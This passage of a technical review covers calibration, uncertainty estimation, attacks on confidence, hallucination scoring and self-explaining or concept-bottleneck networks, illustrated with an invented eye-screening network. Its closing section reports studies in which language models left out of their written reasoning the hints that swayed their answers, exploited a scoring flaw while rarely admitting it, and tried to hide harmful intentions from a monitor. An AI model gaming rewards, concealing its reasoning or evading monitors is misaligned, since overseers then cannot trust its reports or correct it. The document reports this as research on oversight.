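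Finally, plotting error against the share of cases answered shows how the error rate would change if a network abstained when it was least confident. The eye network gets 35% of its answers wrong when it answers every case, and 30% wrong when it answers only the half it is most confident about. The table compares four invented networks that give the same 200 answers with different levels of confidence.

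| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error, all answered | Error, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 | 35% | 30% |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 35% | 30% |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | 35% | 35% |
| 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.34 | 0.336 | 1.00 | 35% | 0% |

The last network has the worst calibration error and Brier score, but a clinic that knew about its pattern of confidence could catch every mistake by referring all answers below 98.5%. Its calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. It is 0.34 if the answers at 98% and 99% share a group and 0.35 if they don't. Grouping can distort the calibration error more when overconfident and underconfident answers fall into the same group and their errors cancel out.

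### When to abstain

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the clinic, a referral to a specialist 0 points, and a wrong answer −4 points. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, giving it is worth p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is better than a referral only if p is above 80%.

The first network in the table would therefore answer the 100 photographs at 90% confidence. Only 70 of those answers are right, so the clinic scores 70 − 4 × 30 = −50 and would have done better to refer everyone. The second and third networks refer everyone and score 0. The last network answers everything and scores −150, despite its perfect ranking.

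When a model is calibrated, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time, so a clinic can interpret an 80% threshold. How much the clinic gains from using a threshold depends on how well the model's confidence scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones. With enough labelled photographs, the clinic can also choose a threshold by measuring the error rate at different thresholds, without relying on calibration. Both approaches assume that the relationship between confidence and error stays the same after the test.

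### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held back from training. A value above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its answers. In a network with two classes, a T of about 2.6 turns 90% confidence into 70%, which is the correction the first network in the table needs. But it also turns 60% into 54%, so a single T can't correct both groups. The method assumes that the network will be as overconfident on new inputs as on the held-back ones. If engineers choose T on clear photographs, it will not reflect how the network behaves in the dim room.

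An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights. Engineers average the networks' probabilities, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe the variation among the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Dropout, which takes less computation, switches off random neurons in one network and compares repeated runs. Both methods depend on outputs varying where the training data were uninformative. But if traces of a particular camera predict disease in the training data, every network in the ensemble may rely on them and make the same mistake.

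Conformal prediction returns a set of classes, or a range of numbers, that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For the eye network, the steps could be:

1. Take 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. For each one, subtract the probability of the true class from 1.
3. Sort the results and use the 950th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, include every class whose own result is no higher than the cut-off.

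If the set contains both "healthy" and "diseased", the clinic can refer the patient. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but it requires the new photographs to come from the same distribution as the 999. It also holds only on average. A network whose sets contain the right answer for all 800 clear photographs and 150 of the 200 dim ones meets the 95% target, although its sets miss the right answer for a quarter of the patients in the dim room.

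Prabhushankar and AlRegib prefer scores based on gradients. In training, a gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. At inference the true label is unknown, so they compare the network's output with an artificial label that marks every class as correct, and measure the size of the resulting gradient in each layer. They take a large gradient as a sign that the input is far from what the network has learned. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradients were much smaller for digits than for images from other datasets.

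A second classifier then uses these gradient sizes to decide whether to trust the answer. Engineers train it on ordinary inputs and on adversarial, noisy or unfamiliar ones, so the method depends on future problems resembling those examples. This weakens the slides' case for acting at inference, which is partly that the unusual data may not be available in advance.

### Calibration under distribution shift

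Calibration error can be a robustness target, with lighting or the camera as the modifier. In an early large comparison of this kind, published in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested altered digits, news posts and advertising data. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both declined as the shift grew, with every method tested.

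Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably under strong distortion. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no calibration. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

More recent work has tested natural shifts and newer networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including grading diabetic eye disease in photographs taken in different places with different equipment. Networks that started from foundation models, already trained on very large datasets, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles improved calibration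 further, and an ensemble of networks built on foundation models gave the best results overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective step for single networks was adding texture images, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This probably helps by lowering confidence in general, which would also explain why calibration on ordinary images often got worse, including in the eye task. In ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse under shift too.

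A clinic might accept a larger average calibration gap to reduce overconfidence on dim photographs. Suppose its eye network is perfectly calibrated on 800 clear photographs but overconfident by 30 percentage points on 200 dim ones, so its average gap is 6 points. If a new method reduces the gap on dim photographs to 20 points but makes the network underconfident by 4 points on clear ones, the average gap rises to 7.2 points. The change is still worthwhile if most of the harm comes from confident mistakes on dim photographs.

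Calibration corrections fitted only to ordinary data fail under strong shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on satellite images and found that, under heavy cloud, temperature scaling changed the calibration error only from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can even make calibration worse. This could happen if a network is right on 90% of ordinary images but gives only 80% confidence. Calibration raises its confidence to 90%, so on shifted images where it is right 60% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 30.

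A more promising idea is to adjust confidence according to how well the training data cover the region around each input. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to object detection in driving scenes, where it consistently worked better on corrupted inputs than the same corrections without the adjustment. A similar method tested by Roschewitz and colleagues helped substantially with mammograms, made little difference on many tasks, and sometimes worsened calibration on microscope images of tissue.

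Ensembles are not a complete solution either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they only partly reduced the error under heavy cloud. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that ensembles responded only partly to heavy noise in six small datasets and that dropout hardly responded at all, although the paper promotes a rival method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, adds that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from using several times as much compute for training.

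The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction can fail when the data distribution shifts, as its assumption suggests. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested four conformal methods on seven datasets. Without a shift, their predicted ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. This coverage declined under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift, where no method that was unable to abstain reached its target coverage.

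A buyer therefore can't infer calibration in the clinic from calibration in the laboratory. The clinic needs labelled photographs from its own rooms.

### Confidence under attack

An attacker can change a network's confidence without changing its label. The linear classifier from earlier sections gives a certain photograph a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% under the usual conversion, 1 / (1 + e^−score). Moving every pixel by 0.01, half the change needed to flip the label, can lower the score to 1 or raise it to 3. The probability then becomes 73% or 95%, and the label stays the same.

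If a clinic refers every answer with less than 80% confidence to a specialist, an attacker could lower the network's confidence on easy cases and flood the specialist with referrals. The attacker could also raise the network's confidence in a wrong "healthy" diagnosis from 73% to 88%, so that nobody would review the case. Neither change counts as a failure under ordinary adversarial robustness, though a Lipschitz bound limits both.

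It might seem easier to detect attacks than to classify attacked images correctly, since a detector only has to reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is small. Suppose a network correctly classifies an original image and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right answer or rejects it. This network can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is right for every altered version within ε/2:

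1. Run the network on the altered image. If it answers, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the network accepts the original. Any image the search finds also lies within ε/2 of the altered image, so it lies within ε of the original. The network never gives a wrong answer within ε of the original, so its answer on the image found must be right.

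The search would take far too long to yield a usable classifier, so Tramèr instead uses the proof to test whether detectors' claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Unlimited computing time might explain the gap, but Tramèr argues that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and later attacks completely broke many of them.

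Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector robust at ε by rejecting inputs within ε/2 of a decision boundary. The network of Leino and colleagues works in much the same way, and both reject some unaltered images. Allowing rejection therefore doubles the distance at which a network is safe, which is useful but far less than the published detectors seemed to achieve. The result covers only attacks limited by distance, so it does not apply to a photograph from an unfamiliar camera.

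### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually score detection by AUROC as well, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The simplest uncertainty score is low confidence, but a network is always overconfident on new classes. The network that can only answer dog, cat, horse or bird must give one of them a probability of at least 25%, even for a sheep.

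Neural networks are often much too confident about unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on digits, most methods still gave confident answers. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data either.

A classifier can be confident about inputs unlike any in its training data, partly because its confidence depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary, not on how close it is to the training data. For example, multiplying every pixel value of a very dark picture by five can raise a linear classifier's score from 2 to 10 and its confidence from 88% to 99.995%, even if no training picture was that bright.

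No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose one accepts 95% of familiar photographs and flags the other 5%. A new source might produce only photographs that the detector accepts, perhaps because its patients have a new disease that leaves few visible traces. The detector would then flag none of them, which is worse than flagging 5% at random. Engineers can rule this out only by assuming something about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

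False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings when a problem is rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it flags about 59 photographs, of which 9 are unfamiliar. The specialist may soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Stated confidence in language models

A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to each possible next word, which companies often keep hidden, or by the number it writes when asked how sure it is. According to earlier work reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the written number can be the more reliable measure in models trained to follow instructions. But models tend to be overconfident, and the wording of the request strongly affects the number they give. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to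 be consistent, cites findings that reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, can worsen calibration.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private, four-option multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

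Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Companies have since released newer models, so these scores don't describe the current best models.

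A model can have a worse Brier score than random guessing and still be well calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while random guessing scores 0.1875. A calibrated model can't score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's higher score proves poor calibration. Scores between 0.1875 and 0.25 could come from hard questions, poor calibration or both.

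ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that good models were underconfident about the unknowable questions. They stated 25% but guessed right considerably more often. Most refusals to answer occurred on the questions about books, mainly because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so a refusal is not always a sign of uncertainty.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines score answers this way.

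Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8 the deduction is 4 points, as in the eye clinic. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. By varying t, testers can check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises, without asking it for a percentage.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

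They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes, since a developer can train a model to abstain regardless of what the public tests reward.

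Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Calibration does not prevent these errors. A model with no information about a birthday is calibrated if it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, but if it then writes one of them, it will almost certainly be wrong. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

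### The latest measurements

Artificial Analysis's benchmark AA-Omniscience reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that this rate is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In June 2026, the rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

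By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). If the updated version counts errors in the same way, the improvement is very large. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right would give 43 wrong answers at a rate of 86%, but only about two at 4.2%.

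Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks two other models highest for accuracy on the updated benchmark, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Users may prefer one of these if they can check the answers, or a model that declines to answer more often if they can't.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good calibration, because a model can achieve it by declining questions it would have answered correctly. The minimum of 45% correct excludes only the most extreme cases of this. Testing the same model at several stated penalties for wrong answers would be more informative. A model that can judge its chances of being right should answer many more questions when the penalty is 1 point than when it is 9.

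## Self-explanation as a criterion of robustness

A doctor can tell from a confidence score that an answer may be wrong, but the score gives no reasoning to check. The CVPR tutorial also calls for networks that explain their decisions. People who want this may hope that the explanation will stay the same when the light dims, that a network built to explain itself will be more accurate in poor conditions, or that doctors will catch more of its errors. The evidence for these hopes differs.

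### Explanations made afterwards

Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc: a separate method computes them after the network has answered. For example, a saliency map colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the network's score for a class. Grad-CAM marks the regions of a picture that most raised the score of the chosen class. The network would give the same answer without either map, so the maps are not guaranteed to reflect how it reached that answer.

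A self-explanation is a network's own account of its decision, produced either as part of making the decision or alongside it. An account that is part of making the decision must have influenced the answer, but one produced alongside it may not have.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) sets three requirements for explanations. Explicitness means people can understand the explanation immediately. Faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what actually determined the output. Stability means similar inputs get similar explanations. In one of the paper's examples, adding faint noise to a picture of a handwritten digit changed the network's probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed several post-hoc explanations.

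Calling an explanation stable is a robustness claim in the four-part sense, where the explanation is the target and the noise is the modifier. Stability alone is worth little, because a map that always marks the centre of the picture is perfectly stable. If a network relies on different things in two similar photographs, a faithful explanation has to differ between them too.

### Self-explaining networks

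The network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed computes its score as a sum:

f(x) = θ₁(x) · h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x) · hₖ(x)

Each h is a concept, a number that measures how strongly a feature is present. Each θ is that concept's relevance, which another part of the network computes from the same input. Suppose the invented eye network rates bleeding at 0.8 with a relevance of 3, fatty deposits at 0.1 with a relevance of 2, and a clear central retina at 0.6 with a relevance of −1. The score is 2.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 2, and the explanation is the list of concepts and relevances.

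The formula alone guarantees little, because the relevances can depend on the input in any way. For example, if a network has one concept, h, whose relevance always equals its value, the score is h². At h = 1 the stated relevance is 1, so a reader would expect raising h by 0.1 to add 0.1 to the score, but it adds 0.21. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty that grows with the gap between how the score responds to small changes and how it would respond if the relevances were fixed.

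Experts can define the concepts, or the network can learn them. If the network learns them, engineers train it to reconstruct each picture from a few concepts, then show people the training pictures in which each concept is strongest. One concept learned from handwritten digits seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s, but people had to infer this themselves.

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search near an input x for the neighbour x′ that changes the relevances most, compared with how much it changes the concepts:

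L(x) = the largest value of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖  for x′ within ε of x

A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. If a slight change to the photograph moves the bleeding concept from 0.8 to 0.7 and its relevance from 3 to 1, the ratio is 2 / 0.1 = 20. Self-explaining networks were consistently more stable than the post-hoc methods in the comparison. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, at least on digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at its strongest.

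But the measure can miss a complete change of explanation. Suppose invisible noise lowers the bleeding concept from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises fatty deposits from 0.1 to 1.0, while the relevances stay the same. The score is still 2, but the main reason for it has switched from bleeding to deposits. Yet the ratio is zero, the best possible value. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes attacks of this kind, which change the explanation significantly but leave the output unchanged. It identifies the first stage, which turns the input into concepts, as the weak point.

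Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing one concept at a time and comparing the drop in probability with the concept's stated relevance. In their design, removing a concept subtracts exactly its contribution from the score. A good result therefore confirms how the concepts combine, but not that the concept labelled "bleeding" responds to bleeding. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several self-explaining networks for graphs, which are data made of linked points, and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

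### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) trains one layer of an ordinary network to predict concepts that people have named in advance, with one neuron per concept. Later layers receive only these predictions. An eye network built this way would first estimate bleeding, deposits and swelling, then use only those estimates to decide whether to refer the patient. A doctor could read the estimates and edit a wrong one to correct the decision.

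Engineers can train the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In joint training, both stages learn together, and the engineers choose how heavily to weight concept errors.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee X-rays with ten clinical signs and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and shuffling the pairings in testing.

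| Network | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong | Bird species wrong, backgrounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The shuffling hurt the standard network's accuracy most because that network had learned to use the background. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to wing colour. This is evidence that a bottleneck can improve robustness, although every network still misclassified about half the birds or more. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the shift. For example, a bottleneck would not protect the eye network from misleading camera traces if those traces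 predicted bleeding as well as disease.

Naming the concepts before training also made concept predictions more accurate. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes from a standard network after training, they got 9% wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models.

### Leakage

The concept estimates are usually probabilities, and their exact values can carry information about things that are not on the list of concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the eye network gives bleeding a probability of 0.91 when the patient also has a tumour, which is not on the list, and 0.89 when there is only bleeding. Both estimates correctly indicate bleeding, but the second stage can use the difference between them to detect the tumour.

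Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts don't cover. Training can cause the network to encode that information in its estimate of tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information, with unpredictable results.

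Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as the information a concept's estimate carries about the final answer beyond what the true concept does. Suppose two concepts are each present half the time, independently, and the right answer is "yes" if at least one is present. Knowing the first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer, and knowing the answer provides 0.81. If the estimate for the first concept fully reveals the answer, it leaks the difference, 0.5 bits. They trained networks on a problem of this form. When they put little weight on the concepts, the estimates for the first concept resembled the answer more than they resembled the concept. A second score measures how much the estimates leak about one another.

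The simplest remedy is to train the two stages independently and pass only "yes" or "no" to the second. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts leak more than probabilities, but this can't be true of independent training, because the second stage can't learn a hidden code. The remedy may reduce accuracy, as the bird results suggest. It also doesn't suit every design. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that networks which represent each concept by a list of numbers tend to leak more. Some newer networks take their concepts from a language model, so nobody has to label pictures, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the concepts in one such design are never yes-or-no values.

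Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary. Real lists of concepts are incomplete, and a network that can't use "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. With suitable training, a leaky network can be accurate and still respond well to corrections. This is a good defence of leaky networks as predictors, but a weaker defence of their explanations. A doctor who reads "bleeding" on the screen won't learn that the network based its prediction on a tumour. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no network with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. Still, a strict yes-or-no bottleneck decides from the listed concepts alone, so the doctor at least knows what it left out.

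A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each one once. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer. Another design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. To detect this, one can change the concepts and check whether the answer changes, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does.

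### Contrastive explanation

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the idea to images by adapting Grad-CAM to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?"

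*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. For the question "Why spoonbill?", the explanation map marks the head and body, which does little to distinguish the bird from a flamingo, since flamingos are pink and round too. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the map marks the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shaped curve. The map only marks a region, and a person has to know what is special about it. AlRegib and Prabhushankar also consider the question "What if not P?", where P is the network's prediction, and propose using all these explanations as reasons while the network is still deciding.

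Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, built a classifier on this principle:

1. An ordinary trained network classifies the image.
2. A program computes gradients for the last layer, using the artificial label described earlier that marks every class as correct.
3. The program collects these gradients in a list, which has 640 numbers for a small network with ten classes.
4. A second, much smaller network turns the list into the final answer. Engineers train it on gradients from the original, undamaged training images.

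They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. The second stage raised a small network's accuracy on these photographs from 67.9% to 71.4% and cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.07. On undamaged photographs, accuracy hardly changed (91.0% before and 90.9% after), as their theory predicts. When the first network had already trained with AugMix, a strong method of varying the training images, accuracy on damaged photographs was 89.9% with or without the second stage, though the calibration error fell by 43%.

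Accuracy rose by more than five points for seven kinds of damage, but only slightly for changes in brightness and contrast. The method would therefore probably not improve the eye network's accuracy much in the dim room, although it might make the confidence scores there more trustworthy.

Explaining probably did not produce these gains, because the gradients contain no new information. Each one is the list of 64 features that enter the last layer, multiplied by a number that depends on the score of one class. The second network gets the same information in a form that seems easier to use, and nobody reads an explanation. Extra layers are not the reason for the gains either, since adding layers to the ordinary network lowered its accuracy to between 63.6% and 66.9%. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call the gradients post-hoc and not causal, and warn that the second stage strengthens any bias in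 the first.

### Whether explaining makes a network robust

In lecture slides, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) list the assumption that a more robust model is easier to explain. The best evidence for a link comes from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This fits their argument that ordinary networks rely on many faint features that robust ones have to ignore. The KDD tutorial *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021) goes further and attributes many apparent faults in explanations to the networks' lack of robustness.

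This evidence shows that making a network robust can make it easier to explain, but not that building in explanations makes a network robust. A readable map is also not always more faithful than a noisy one, which may accurately describe a network that depends on faint patterns.

There is also direct evidence that explanations can fail while predictions hold. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on concept bottlenecks that delete a concept, insert one, or do both without changing the predicted label. In another experiment they review, researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and the networks still predicted values for that concept, so the networks must have been using something else in the picture.

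Published results conflict on whether bottlenecks make predictions more robust. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reported that bottlenecks improved accuracy under attack, while Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that the concepts themselves were easy to disturb. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to differences in where researchers measure robustness, what they change and how hard the task is.

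To separate these, they used a program that generates pictures from random numbers and has a layer of concepts in the middle. They could alter a picture gradually by nudging the random numbers, or switch individual concepts. They compared an ordinary network with a bottleneck model built on the same base.

With random changes to pictures of birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary network at every strength tested, but the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. On an easier task with ten familiar classes, neither network changed its answers much. The bottleneck model withstood deliberate attacks on the random numbers better than the ordinary network, but attacks on the concepts worse. Using more concepts didn't consistently help. On the easier task with 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed 9.29% of its answers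 under the largest switches and the ordinary network 9.42%. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%.

These experiments used only generated pictures and bottlenecks that Zhang and colleagues added to networks that were already trained. Some of the changed answers may have been right, since a bird with a different wing colour can belong to a different species. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that bottlenecks make networks robust. A buyer who wants a robust eye network has to test its predictions and its concepts separately.

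### Testing faithfulness by hiding parts of the image

If a map marks the pixels that determined an answer, hiding them should change the answer. Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe three tests based on this idea, each of which gives some bad explanations high scores.

| Test | Procedure | What it wrongly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Keep only the marked region and check whether the answer stays the same | Large regions |
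| Pixel deletion and insertion | Remove pixels one by one in order of importance, or add them to a grey image, and follow the probability of the class | Scattered pixels |
| Structure deletion and insertion | Keep only what lies above a cut-off in the map, then compare accuracy with the number of bits needed to store the result | Adversarial patterns |

A map that marks the whole photograph passes the masking test perfectly. The deletion and insertion tests avoid this problem by rewarding maps that rank the decisive pixels first. If the predicted class's probability falls quickly as the top-ranked pixels are deleted, this suggests that they were necessary, and if it rises quickly as they are inserted, this suggests that they were sufficient.

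Prabhushankar and AlRegib object that people see shapes, not single pixels, so scattered dots are not an explanation. This objection concerns explicitness. The linear classifier described earlier depends on thousands of separate pixels, so a map of scattered dots would be faithful to it but useless to a doctor.

All three tests can also mislead because a photograph with a black patch is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Replacing the pixels with an average colour only makes the patch less conspicuous. Self-explaining networks have an advantage because engineers can remove a concept without changing the image.

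The slides also include the remark "Network evaluations have nothing to do with human Explainability!" A map can pass every such test without helping anyone, so researchers also have to test explanations on people.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Rory Sayres and colleagues ran such a test on eye screening in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019). Ten eye doctors graded photographs without help, with a network's grades, or with its grades and a heat map. On average, they detected 79.4% of moderate or worse cases without help, 87.5% with the grades and 88.7% with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from the grades. For patients without the disease, the doctors were less accurate with grades and heat maps than without help, perhaps because they took coloured patches as signs of disease.

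Other experiments show more clearly that explanations can make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of the people and the system. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation in *HIVE* (2022). People tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

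Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of a fallible AI system. In hard mazes, explanations reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, they made little difference. Similarly, if a network that reads retinal images marks one small spot of bleeding, a specialist can check it in seconds. A map that colours half the retina can't be checked that quickly, and may only make the answer look better supported.

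### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is useful as a self-explanation because the model produces it as part of reaching the answer and anyone can read it, but it can leave out the reasons that led to the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

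They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned this in fewer than 2% of its written solutions.

Hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The 0.04% is compatible with the 25% from the hint test because a model can answer pairs of questions consistently and still not mention a hint that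 influenced it.

A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of reasoning from reasoning that only justifies an answer. When a harmful task was hard enough to require written steps, models had difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitoring program unless they had substantial help.

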